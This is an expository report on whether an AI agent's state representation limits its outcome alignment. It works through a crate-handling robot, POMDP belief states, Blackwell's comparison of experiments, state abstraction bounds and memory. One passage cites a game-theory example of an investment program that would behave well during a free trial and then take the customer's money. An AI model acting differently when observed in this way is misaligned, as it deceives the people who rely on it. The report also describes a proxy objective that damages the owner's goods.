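# Whether an agent's alignment is limited by its state representation

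## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

An artificial agent is a system that takes in information and acts on it, such as a warehouse robot, a program that trades shares or a language model that carries out tasks on a computer. It chooses its actions using an internal summary of the inputs it has received so far, and that summary leaves things out. AI alignment is the effort to make these agents serve human values or intentions. The omissions may limit alignment in a way that no learning algorithm can overcome. Whether they do is a question for control theory, reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) and the philosophy of what alignment is.

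Any agent that is part of the world it acts on must leave some things out of its state representation. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems such agents face, starts from the fact that they are smaller than their environment and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. If any omission were enough to cause misalignment, every such agent would be misaligned, including people. The claim is more interesting if it specifies which omissions matter, and that requires fairly exact terms.

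### A robot that moves crates

A robot moves crates in a warehouse. Half of the crates are sturdy and half are fragile. They arrive in random order and look the same from outside. The robot can handle each one fast or slowly, and the owner of the warehouse values the results like this:

| | Sturdy crate | Fragile crate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast handling | +10 | −30 |
| Slow handling | +4 | +4 |

The numbers measure what the owner cares about. The robot need not receive them as a signal or have any access to them.

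The *state* is a full description of the situation, including everything that affects what happens next and how good it is, so it includes whether the crate on the belt is fragile. An *observation* is what the agent receives from its sensors or other inputs at one moment, here a camera image of a closed crate. The *observation model* gives the probability of each observation in each state. In this warehouse, both kinds of crate produce the same images with the same probabilities. *Partial observability* means that observations do not reveal the full state. The agent's *history* is the sequence of all its past observations and actions.

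Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, set out the standard formal model (a POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process). At time t the system is in state S_t and the agent takes action A_t. The probabilities of the next state and the next observation depend only on S_t and A_t, and so does the value of the step, r(S_t, A_t). Since the history grows without end, a practical agent keeps a summary Z_t and updates it by a rule φ, which computes the new summary from the old one, the new observation Y_{t+1} and the action just taken:

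Z_{t+1} = φ(Z_t, Y_{t+1}, A_t)

Sinha and Mahajan call Z_t the "agent state". *State representation* is a less misleading name, because Z_t may omit most of what the state contains. Two different states are *merged states* when they have the same representation, as with the sturdy and the fragile crate.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each representation. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) also counts the rule for updating memory as part of the policy, which makes sense for an engineer who can choose both. A claim that the representation limits alignment has to separate the two rules, because the policy determines how the agent acts on the distinctions that the updating rule lets it make.

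A summary can be much shorter than the history and still support an equally good policy. Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions that are together sufficient for the best policy based on a summary to do as well as the best policy based on the complete history. The summary must predict both the expected value of each action and the summary's own next value as well as the complete history does. The belief state, which is the probability that the agent should assign to each possible state given everything it has seen and done, always meets these conditions. A window of the last few observations may not. Both conditions compare the summary only with the history, not with the state. A robot that remembered every pixel of every crate would meet them and still fail to distinguish sturdy crates from fragile ones, because the history never contained the difference.

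The *objective* is the function that designers build or train the agent to maximise. It might be the owner's table or the number of crates moved per hour. The second would be a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for human values but captures them imperfectly.

Using these terms assumes that there is a complete state, which the agent can fail to capture. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) questions that assumption. It argues that an agent partly makes its own state by rearranging its surroundings, as a person tidies a desk before working or writes an address in a notebook, and that no description independent of the agent is the relevant standard. This is a serious point about how agents ought to work, but it is a weaker objection to a claim about human values, because whether the glass in the crate breaks doesn't depend on the robot's point of view,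 and it matters to the owner.

### Outcome and intent

People use the word "alignment" for several different things. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a common definition covers an AI's goals, values and behaviours, but researchers understand so little about what goals today's systems have, if any, that in practice they work only on behaviour. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) draw a similar distinction in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. Under their first concept, task reliability, a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent outputs possible. Under their second, takeover avoidance, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world. A clumsy system with a harmless goal is misaligned only in the first sense.

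In this report, *outcome alignment* means how good the results of an agent's behaviour are by the human's values, measured as expected value. *Intent alignment* means whether the agent is trying to do what the human wants, whatever the result. Suppose a robot whose only aim is to do what its owner wants mistakes a fragile crate for a sturdy one and smashes the contents. The damage counts fully against its outcome alignment, but its intent alignment is no lower, because its mistake was about a fact. Better sensors would make it a better assistant without improving its motives.

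The claim about a ceiling is plainest for outcome alignment, because outcome alignment comes with a natural yardstick. Let V_full be the best expected human value that any policy could attain with full sight of the state, and V_Z the best that any policy could attain with the representation Z. The *representation loss* is the difference:

representation loss = V_full − V_Z

The loss is never negative, since an agent with full sight could always ignore the extra information.

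To a degree, this relabels a limit on ability as a limit on alignment, and anyone who reserves "alignment" for motives will want to call the result something else. Others treat information as part of alignment. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) borrows from the economics of delegation, where an agent acts on behalf of a principal, and traces misalignment along three interacting axes: the agent's objectives, its information, and the principals it serves. A standard and costly problem in that literature is an employee who shares the firm's goals but lacks the facts.

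### The argument

With these terms in place the claim becomes a short argument.

1. The agent's behaviour depends on the world only through its state representation.
2. Some merged states call for different actions by human values.
3. The measure of alignment is the outcome under those values.

Therefore no policy on that representation reaches full alignment, where full alignment means an expected value of V_full.

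The warehouse robot has the same representation in front of a sturdy crate as in front of a fragile one, so it takes the same action in both cases, or draws its action from the same probabilities. Fast handling is better for the sturdy crate (+10, against +4 for slow handling), and slow handling is better for the fragile one (+4, against −30 for fast handling). Every policy therefore gives up value on at least one kind of crate. The argument needs no premise about the learning algorithm, because it covers every policy that an algorithm could select.

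Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. If another part of the machine responds to fragility, then the machine's state representation includes more than was described. But the premise covers only the agent, and a person who watches the belt and can stop the arm is not part of the agent.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which is a substantive claim about the world and about what people value. If the −30 in the table were +5, fast handling would be best for both kinds of crate, and the robot's inability to tell them apart would do no harm. So "call for different actions" has to mean that no single action is best, or tied for best, in all of the merged states. The states must also occur. A warehouse that never receives a fragile crate loses nothing by using a robot that cannot recognise one. The argument therefore does not imply that every finite agent is misaligned, because an omission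 matters only where it hides a difference that ought to change the action.

Premise 3 is the one a critic can most reasonably reject. Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that harmful outcomes cannot by themselves establish that a system was misaligned, since an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. Großmann imagines an AI that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, a test based only on later outcomes could relabel that AI as misaligned.

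Part of this objection does not affect the crate argument. The expected value depends on the owner's table and the half-and-half mix of crates, both fixed before the first crate arrives, so nobody is inferring anything from a particular breakage. The rest of the objection does affect the argument, because Großmann likens alignment to negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time, whereas V_full is the score of an agent that knows things the robot could not have known. If V_Z replaces V_full as the standard, full alignment becomes attainable on any representation for which a best policy exists, and the conclusion no longer follows, though the owner still has the broken crates. The right standard probably depends on the purpose, with V_Z suited to deciding whether to blame the robot and V_full to deciding whether to buy it a scanner.

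Großmann also holds that any notion of alignment sensitive to consequences needs an accurate model of the world, and gives a less clear-cut example of premise 2. An AI system helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction that is harmless as far as anyone knows, but a pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction already exists unnoticed in the wild. The world with the pathogen and the world without it are merged states for the system, and on a cautious view of human values, the system should answer the company's request differently in each.

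### What fixes the representation

The phrase "whatever learning algorithm trains it" needs care because an agent's representation can come from different sources. Sensors determine part of it. If a camera cannot see through a lid, no processing of its images will remove that limit. Designers determine another part by choosing which inputs the agent receives, what form they take, and how many past observations it keeps.

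The designers' choice of representation can matter even when the alternatives carry the same information. *Beyond Information Sufficiency* reports an experiment in which a robot arm learned to reach for targets with two equally informative sets of nine input numbers, one based on the arm's joints and one on positions in space. When the arm took its commands as velocities in space, success rates with the two sets differed by more than 60 percentage points. A representation loss concerns the best policy a representation allows, which training may fail to find, so this gap does not count as one.

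Training determines the rest. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns its own internal summary along with its behaviour. A robot trained only on sturdy crates might learn to discard the word GLASS stencilled on a lid because reading it never helped. The argument still applies to the summary the robot learned, but a different algorithm or different training data could have produced a better summary and a higher limit. Only the limit set by the observations themselves holds for every algorithm.

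### Three different limits

The claim has no known single originator, and related claims in the literature differ. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, hold that an agent must share people's concepts before it can share their values. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, puts aligning state representations before aligning values in the order of operation. Neither claim is about V_full and V_Z. Discussions of representation and alignment tend to conflate at least three limits, each of which can occur in the warehouse without the other two.

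The three premises establish a limit on what the agent can do. The engineers have given the robot the owner's table with every entry correct, and the robot maximises it faithfully. It still cannot match its handling to the crate, because the crates look alike to it.

**An agent's state representation can limit what its objective can refer to.** The robot may have a scanner that tells fragile crates from sturdy ones, while its designers can write the objective only in terms of the quantities its software records, which are crates moved and time taken. If nothing in the software corresponds to broken contents, the robot will handle every crate fast, including those it has correctly identified as fragile. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a general form of this problem, in which a human cares about many attributes of the world but the robot's objective depends on only some of them,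 because listing them all is intractable.

This limit can also apply to intent alignment, since it is hard to see how an agent could try to prevent something that its objective cannot express. An agent with no notion of breakage might avoid the limit by aiming at "whatever the owner wants", provided that something in its state representation represents the owner and the owner's wants.

**Feedback can limit what an agent learns about its objective.** Suppose the robot has the scanner and a record of breakages, and has to learn from the owner's feedback how much a breakage matters. If the owner only ever acknowledges the number of crates delivered, an owner who minds about broken glass will send the same messages as one who doesn't, and the robot can't tell which owner it has, however many messages it receives. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple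 example of a related failure, in which the agent knows which state is good but receives the same observation whatever it does, so it can never discover which of its two actions leads to that state.

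## What an agent cannot do when two situations look the same to it

The warehouse robot's loss from treating all crates alike illustrates a general bound, which holds for any task and any set of human values.

### Why merging states cannot help

Suppose a situation has a fine representation Z and a coarse representation W, which merges some of the states that Z distinguishes. Formally, W = g(Z) for some function g, so anyone who knows Z can work out W. If Z is "fragile, 12 kg", W might be "12 kg".

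Now pick any policy π that an agent could follow using W. An agent with Z can follow it too, by computing g(Z) and doing whatever π prescribes. The two agents then take the same actions with the same probabilities in every state, so they earn the same expected value. Every policy on W therefore has a twin on Z, and Z may allow other policies besides. The best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any part of it, so

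V_Z ≥ V_W

The proof also holds for tasks with many steps, as long as W_t = g(Z_t) at every step. Both agents start in the same situation and take the same action, so they face the same probabilities for what comes next, and the same argument applies at each later step. The condition can fail when the agents differ in memory. For example, a robot with a sharp camera and no memory does not have a finer representation, in this sense, than a robot with a blurred camera and a long memory, so the bound does not rank the two.

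In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call this result, that the value of information is never negative, a classic theorem of single-agent decision making. The restriction to a single agent is necessary because, as they note, making something common knowledge can leave every player worse off in games with competing interests. The theorem applies in the warehouse because nobody there reacts to what the robot knows. It also ignores how much computation the agent needs and how hard it is to learn. Engineers often merge states for good reasons, such as faster training, but doing so cannot raise the best attainable value.

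### The loss in a single decision

Let u(s, a) be the human value of action a in state s. An agent with full sight picks the best action in each state. An agent with representation z has to pick the action with the best average over all the states that z might stand for. For a one-step decision, the difference is

representation loss = E[max_a u(s, a)] − E_z[max_a E[u(s, a) | z]]

Here E is an average over states, weighted by their probabilities, and E_z is an average over representations.

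For the crates, full sight means fast handling for the sturdy half and slow handling for the fragile half:

½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7

Without sight the robot has one choice to make for all crates.

- Fast: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−30) = −10
- Slow: 4

Slow handling is better, so the best attainable value is 4 and the loss is 7 − 4 = 3. This robot breaks nothing, and its whole loss comes from the time it wastes on sturdy crates, which lowers the value by 6 on half of all crates.

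Now give the robot a sensor that labels each crate "sturdy" or "fragile" and is right with probability q for either kind, where q is at least ½. The two kinds are equally common, so each label appears on half the crates, and a crate with the label "sturdy" really is sturdy with probability q. The expected value of fast handling is then

- with the label "sturdy": 10q − 30(1 − q) = 40q − 30
- with the label "fragile": 10(1 − q) − 30q = 10 − 40q

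Slow handling gives 4 either way. With the label "fragile", fast handling is worth −10 at most, so the robot should go slowly. With the label "sturdy", it should go fast only if 40q − 30 is more than 4, which means q > 0.85. At any lower accuracy the best policy ignores the label and still earns 4, so the sensor is worthless. Above 0.85 the robot acts on the label and earns

½ × (40q − 30) + ½ × 4 = 20q − 13

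That is 5 at q = 0.9, which leaves a loss of 2, and 7 at q = 1, which leaves no loss.

The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) define the value of a signal as the best expected payoff with it minus the best without it. In one of their examples, a correct guess between two equally likely states has a payoff of 1 and a wrong guess has a payoff of 0, so a sensor of accuracy q is worth q − ½, and any accuracy better than chance helps. With the crates, a sensor that is right 84% of the time is worth nothing, because one mistake is much worse than the other. Going fast with a fragile crate lowers the payoff by 34 compared with the right choice, while going slowly with a sturdy one lowers it by 6. The robot should therefore go fast only when it is more than 85% sure (34/40) that the crate is sturdy, and a single reading from a sensor less accurate than that never makes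 it sure enough.

With the 0.9 sensor, the robot smashes one fragile crate in ten, whereas without a sensor it smashed none. An owner might not expect this, but it is still an improvement by the owner's table, because the time saved on sturdy crates is worth more than the breakages.

### Comparing sensors without knowing what people value

These results depend on the owner's table, but it is sometimes possible to rank two sensors without any table. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when this is possible, using the word "experiment" for what this report calls an observation model.

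The central idea is *garbling*. Sensor B is a garbling of sensor A if someone could produce B's readings from A's by adding noise or dropping detail, with no further access to the state. Take the crate sensor with accuracy 0.9 and flip a random quarter of its labels. A label is now right if it was right and stayed, or was wrong and flipped:

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7

So the sensor with accuracy 0.7 is a garbling of the one with accuracy 0.9. Merging states is a garbling without randomness.

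*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states Blackwell's theorem as the equivalence of three conditions:

- B is a garbling of A.
- Every strategy achievable with B is also achievable with A.
- Every decision-maker does at least as well with A as with B, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever they value.

The argument about twin policies is enough to show that garbling implies the other two conditions. An agent with A can add the noise itself and then act as it would have acted with B. The converse is harder to prove. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell proved it for two possible states and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he gave a new proof of the general result and extended it to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

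The converse has a fairly simple geometric proof when there are finitely many states and readings. An agent's behaviour here means the probability that it takes each action in each state. If B is not a garbling of A, an agent with B can behave in a way that an agent with A cannot, for example by announcing B's reading. The behaviours possible with A form a convex set, because an agent can randomise between any two of them. A flat surface therefore separates the extra behaviour from that set. If the surface's coefficients are used as payoffs, an agent with B can earn strictly more than any agent with A.

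So whenever neither sensor is a garbling of the other, which is the usual situation, A is better under some values and B under others. In *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) call being able to rank two experiments at all "a demanding condition", especially when each provides a single observation.

The warehouse can supply an example. A cautious sensor flags every fragile crate, but also flags one sturdy crate in ten. A lenient sensor never flags a sturdy crate, but misses one fragile crate in ten. Both are right 95% of the time. Let a second owner pack the contents in foam, so that fast handling of a fragile crate is worth +2 instead of −30, with the rest of the table unchanged. For both owners the best policy is to go slowly with flagged crates and fast with the others, and full sight would give 7. The sensors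 give these values:

| | First owner (breakage −30) | Second owner (foam, +2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious sensor | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Lenient sensor | 5.3 | 6.9 |

The first owner should buy the cautious sensor and the second owner the lenient one. Adding noise to either sensor cannot turn it into the other. To avoid all false alarms, as the lenient sensor does, a robot with the cautious sensor would have to ignore every flag, and it would then miss every fragile crate. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives a pair with the same structure, where each sensor reports one state perfectly and the other with 10% noise.

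Rauh and colleagues show that one sensor can carry more Shannon information about the state than another, whatever the states' probabilities, and still be worse for some decision. Their example also shows what the bound covers. States 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. State 0 rewards no action, state 1 rewards one action and state 2 rewards the other. The sensor always reads 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 2. In state 1 it reads 1 two-thirds of the time, so it usually fails to distinguish the two states in which the choice of action matters. The highest expected reward the agent can get with this sensor is 3/8.

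If states 0 and 1 are swapped half the time before the sensor takes its reading, state 1 produces a 1 only a third of the time, and the best attainable value rises to 3/8 × 2/3 + 1/4 = 1/2. Scrambling helps here only because it happens before the reading and so changes which states the sensor confuses. Merging readings or adding noise to them afterward can never raise the best attainable value.

### Which distinctions an agent can do without

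In a one-step decision with finitely many actions, merging states causes no loss exactly when, for each representation, one action is best or tied for best in every state that the representation might stand for. This follows from the loss formula. An action's gap in a state is the difference between its value and the value of the best action there. The representation loss is the average gap when the agent takes the best single action for each representation. Gaps are never negative, so their average is zero only if they are all zero.

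In tasks with many steps, the value of an action includes everything that follows from it. Research on *state abstraction* studies which states an agent can merge in such tasks when the full state is available. Walsh, Li and Littman review five kinds of abstraction in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a decision task in which the agent observes the full state.) The table lists the five kinds, starting with the one that requires merged states to share the most, and gives their results for planning and Q-learning. In planning, the agent has a model of the merged states and computes a policy from it. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action from experience and updates each estimate using the estimates for the next step.

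| What merged states share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (the model) | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Estimates may not settle, but the policy they imply is optimal |
| The best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

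*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) corrects one detail of the theory behind this ordering. Earlier work held that merging states with the same model also preserves the value of every action under every policy. This is false for policies that depend on differences the merging ignores. Suppose some sturdy crates have red stickers and others blue, and a policy handles the red ones fast and the blue ones slowly. The stickers don't affect the model, but under this policy a red crate coming down the belt is worth more than a blue one. The bound on merged states still holds, because an agent that cannot tell the stickers apart cannot follow such a policy.

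In the bottom row of the table, merged states share their best action, so the best policy is available on the merged representation and the representation loss is zero. Surprisingly, planning and Q-learning can both still fail to find that policy. A small example shows why.

A robot at a fork must take a crate to one of two bays. Unloading earns a reward of 10 at the far bay and 2 at the near bay. The drive to the far bay has a reward of −1 and the drive to the near bay has a reward of 0, so the best plan is to go to the far bay, for a total of 10 − 1 = 9. The best action at either bay is to unload, so an abstraction that preserves only the best action can merge the two into a single state, "at a bay".

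Q-learning now keeps a single estimate, v, of the value of unloading at either bay. The far bay looks worth v − 1 and the near bay looks worth v, so whatever v is, the robot goes to the near bay and earns 2 instead of 9. Merging the bays did not harm the robot's choice once it reached one, but it removed the difference in value that the robot needed at the fork. The robot can still follow the policy "far bay, then unload", and a method that compares the total results of whole policies could find it. Walsh and colleagues note that such policy search may still work on this kind of abstraction.

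The thesis *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a similar condition for a wider setting that allows infinitely many underlying states. In that setting, Q-learning converges if and only if merged states have the same optimal action values.

R-Max explores by treating any action it has not tried often enough as highly rewarding. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that R-Max can keep making mistakes without limit, even on an abstraction that guarantees a small loss. In the proof, the algorithm pools its experience from merged states in a short chain and learns a model in which the probability of reaching the goal is zero.

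Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) identify a more general problem in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. When an abstraction merges several states, which one the agent is in can depend on how it got there. Samples from what looks like one state therefore may not be independent, but most guarantees for algorithms that learn a model assume that they are. Starre and colleagues prove a guarantee for R-Max that doesn't require independence, provided the abstraction merges only states with similar models.

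A poor match between algorithm and representation can therefore leave an agent far below V_Z, and in that case a better algorithm would help.

### Merging states that are almost alike

Exact matches between states are rare outside toy problems, so what matters in practice is how much an agent loses by merging similar states. Suppose that, for every action, the values in any two merged states differ by at most ε. In a one-step decision, the agent picks the action with the highest average value across the merged states. In any one of those states, the chosen action's value is at most ε below its average and the best action's value is at most ε above its average, so the agent loses at most 2ε.

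Over many steps the errors build up. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, consider tasks with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, which makes a reward t steps away count γ^t as much as one now. If merged states have optimal action values within ε of each other, the best policy for the merged model loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

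compared with the best policy for the full problem. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the estimates in the merged model inherit errors from later estimates. The other appears because the agent can make a slightly wrong choice at every step.

With γ = 0.9, the largest possible total value is 1/(1 − γ) = 10, and ε = 0.01 guarantees a loss of at most 2. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total is 100, but the same ε gives a bound of 200, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds that total. Limiting the loss to a fifth of the maximum, as before, would require ε = 0.001. These bounds cover the worst case, and the real loss may be far smaller. For the crates, whose values under fast handling differ by 40, the one-step bound is 80 and the actual loss is 3.

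Similar action values are also sufficient but not necessary. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best policy on merged states can be optimal for the full problem under a condition strictly weaker than preserving the whole model, and it bounds the error when that condition fails.

These guarantees apply to human values only if the rewards reflect them. If the designers reward the robot for crates moved per hour, sturdy and fragile crates have identical action values, so ε is zero and merging them is guaranteed not to reduce that rate. But the robot then handles every crate fast, and the owner gets −10 per crate.

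### Incompetence or misalignment

A critic can accept all the mathematics and still object to the word "alignment". A robot that handles sturdy crates slowly because it can't see inside them looks incompetent or badly equipped rather than misaligned. Similarly, we wouldn't normally call a doctor misaligned for missing a tumour that no scan could show.

The case for this view is strong. The robot's objective is the owner's own table, and when it cannot tell the crates apart, it takes the careful option. Emmons and colleagues likewise call an AI assistant perfectly aligned when it shares the human's goals, even though it observes only part of the world. Giving the robot a perfect scanner is also a practical way to tell the two faults apart. If its objective is the owner's table, the owner's result rises from 4 to 7. If its objective is crates per hour, the result stays at −10. Calling both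 robots misaligned hides that the first needs a scanner and the second needs a different objective.

The best reply draws on the example of the two owners and their sensors. The cautious and lenient sensors are equally accurate, and by Blackwell's theorem neither is better for every owner. A robot with the lenient sensor falls 1.7 short of full sight for the first owner but only 0.1 short for the second. Its representation loss therefore measures a mismatch between the distinctions it can make and those a particular person cares about, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by misalignment. The designers also chose the sensor. If they chose it with the second owner in mind and then sold the robot to the first, it would be odd to describe the resulting failure as incompetence.

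This reply is weaker than it seems, because competence also depends on the task. A good bread knife is a poor scalpel, but that isn't a fault in anyone's values. The critic is right about intent alignment. For outcome alignment, the argument about the two owners gives a reason to count the loss, since it shows that nobody can judge a representation adequate without asking whose values the agent is supposed to serve.

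Without a sensor, the agent cannot get the owner more than 4, whatever its objective, training or capability. Calling the failure "misalignment" can therefore mislead an engineer into correcting the objective, and calling it "incompetence" into more training or a more capable model.

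## How memory, noise and active sensing change the limit

The robot that can earn its owner at most 4 per crate has no sensor and nothing useful to remember. Few real agents are this limited. An agent may take several readings, remember what it can no longer see, or act to get information, and any of these can let it distinguish states that look alike at one moment. The table gives the best attainable value per crate under seven arrangements. The claim is that the robot cannot reach full alignment, which here means a value of 7.

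| What the robot observes and keeps | Best value | Does the claim hold as stated? |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | 7 | No, because no states are merged |
| Identical images, no sensor | 4 | Yes |
| One reading from an 80% sensor | 4 | Yes |
| Two such readings, both remembered | 5.24 | Yes, with a smaller loss |
| A label visible only on arrival, then forgotten | 4 | Yes, but only because the robot forgets |
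| The same label, remembered | 7 | No |
| An optional test that costs 0.5 and reveals the contents | 6.5 | The robot falls short of 7, but because of the price, not because of merged states |

Premise 1, that behaviour depends on the world only through the state representation, is true in every row. The rows differ in how much information about the world reaches the representation. The premise becomes false if we read "state representation" as "current observation". This misreading is easy to make because "the agent can't see the difference" seems to refer to the present moment.

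### Remembering weak evidence

A single reading from an 80% sensor is worthless to this owner, because the robot should go fast only when it is more than 85% sure that the crate is sturdy. Now let the robot take two readings of each crate, with independent errors. Both come out "sturdy" with probability

½ × 0.8² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.34

Sturdy crates account for 0.32 of that 0.34, so the robot can be about 94% sure, and fast handling is worth about 7.65. After any other pair of readings it should go slowly. The value per crate is therefore

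0.34 × 7.65 + 0.66 × 4 ≈ 5.24

A robot that keeps only the latest reading gets a value of 4 from the same sensor. Remembering four readings raises the value to about 6.0, and remembering ten raises it to about 6.8. With more readings it approaches 7 but never reaches it. These figures assume that the sensor's errors are independent. If the sensor misreads a crate because of its packaging, it will misread that crate the same way every time, so a thousand readings are no more useful than one.

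Memory matters even more when a clue is perfect but brief. Suppose each crate carries an accurate label that the robot can see only on arrival, some time before it handles the crate. The robot earns 7 if it remembers the label and 4 if it forgets. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar case. A player called Dory sees which of n equally likely events has happened and has to match it twice, but she has forgotten it by the second time. She succeeds one time in n, whereas with memory she would always succeed.

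Berker and colleagues prove that remembering more never makes a lone agent do worse if it plays optimally. They also show that forgetting can make such an agent do worse in only two cases. In the first, which is Dory's, the agent forgets how a chance event turned out. In the second, called absentmindedness, the agent can't tell whether it has already been in its present situation. If neither occurs, the agent can settle its whole plan in advance and do equally well despite forgetting.

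The restriction to a single agent matters here too. In another of their examples, a customer gives an investment program a free trial before trusting it with money. If the program can't remember whether the trial is over, cheating is risky at every stage, so it behaves well and the customer trusts it. A program with perfect memory would behave well during the trial and then take the money. The customer foresees this and doesn't invest, which leaves both worse off.

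### Belief states

A robot that takes many readings of a crate needs to store only one number, the count of "sturdy" readings minus the count of "fragile" ones. Each "sturdy" reading multiplies the odds that the crate is sturdy by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "fragile" reading divides them by 4. Being 85% sure means odds of 17 to 3, so the robot should go fast when the stored number is 2 or more.

That number determines the robot's *belief state*, the probability of each possible state given the history. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the general rule for updating it. Let b(s) be the probability the agent now assigns to state s. If it takes action a and then observes o, its new probability for state s′ is

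b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here T gives the probability of moving from s to s′, and O is the observation model. The sum predicts the world's new state. Multiplying by O gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look identical. When the robot tries to move east, it succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise moves west. If a move would take it out of the row, it stays where it is. At first the robot is equally likely to be in any of the three identical cells. After it tries to move east twice without seeing the goal, its probabilities for the first, second and fourth cells are 10%, 16% and 74%. Although the robot has received the same observation throughout,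 its movements have made that observation informative.

When the agent knows the correct model, its belief state loses nothing relevant from its history. If two histories lead to the same belief state, the agent assigns the current state the same probabilities after either one. What happens next depends on the past only through the current state, so any plan has the same expected value after both histories, and the same plans are best. The agent can compute its next belief state from the present one, the action and the new observation, so it never needs the raw history again. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits this use of belief states to Åström in 1965.

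A simpler summary, such as the most probable state, would not be enough. After one "sturdy" reading, the crate is probably sturdy, but the robot should still go slowly.

### Choosing at random without memory

An agent with no memory can sometimes recover part of the loss by acting at random. Suppose a robot has to alternate between loading the left and right sides of a trolley. Placing a crate on the correct side gives a reward of 10, and the other side is then due. A crate placed on the wrong side gives a reward of −10 and falls off, so the same side is still due. The robot's camera image is always the same. The two sides are equally likely to be due first, and future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step.

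- With full sight, the robot earns 10 at every step, for a total of 100.
- With no memory and a fixed choice, such as "always left", it succeeds at most once and then fails for ever. Its average total is −90.
- With no memory and a coin flip at each step, it is right half the time, for a total of 0.
- If it remembers its last action, it guesses once and then alternates. Whether or not the guess was right, the side it did not choose is now due. Its total is 90.

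This example is adapted from one by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan. Their paper, *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, shows that with large enough rewards and penalties, merging just two states can reduce an agent's return by any amount, and the best random policy can outperform the best deterministic one by any amount. Randomising helps because the robot keeps encountering both states, and they require different actions. A deterministic policy takes the same action in both, whereas a random policy sometimes takes the right action in each.

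Flipping a coin doesn't help the robot with a single crate. If it goes fast with probability p, its expected reward is −10p + 4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0. More generally, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, note that a lone agent with perfect recall never gains by randomising, because it can choose separately for each history and the average value of several actions can't exceed the value of the best one. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) shows that agents without memory never need to randomise at an observation that only one state can produce.

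The mathematics changes when an agent must use the same probability at several points in one run. A well-known illustration is the absent-minded driver, from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. In a version with three identical exits, leaving at the third is worth 10, driving past all three is worth 1 and leaving earlier is worth nothing. A driver who can't remember how many exits have gone by, and who continues at each with probability c, can expect

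10c²(1 − c) + c³

The driver gets 0 by always leaving and 1 by always continuing. The best strategy is to continue with probability c = 20/27 at each exit, which gives an expected payoff of about 1.83. A driver who can count the exits gets 10, so randomising recovers only a small part of the payoff lost by forgetting.

An agent can use a clock as memory. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) describes an agent moving along a row of cells. In each cell, one action earns +1 and moves the agent on, while the other earns −1 and sends it back to the start. The agent sees only the colour of its cell, and cells of the same colour can need different actions. With its full history, it can attain a total of 10. If it must always take the same action for a given colour, it can attain only 4.02. If its choice of action can also depend on the time step, in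 a cycle that repeats every three steps, it can attain 7.48 while still seeing only the colour. With a nine-step cycle, it can attain 9.61.

*Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks, although finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Randomising makes an agent's behaviour harder to predict, and *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) favours deterministic policies where predictability and safety are essential. The owner of a heavy robot arm might reasonably want a deterministic policy even if its average value is lower.

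### Paying to find out

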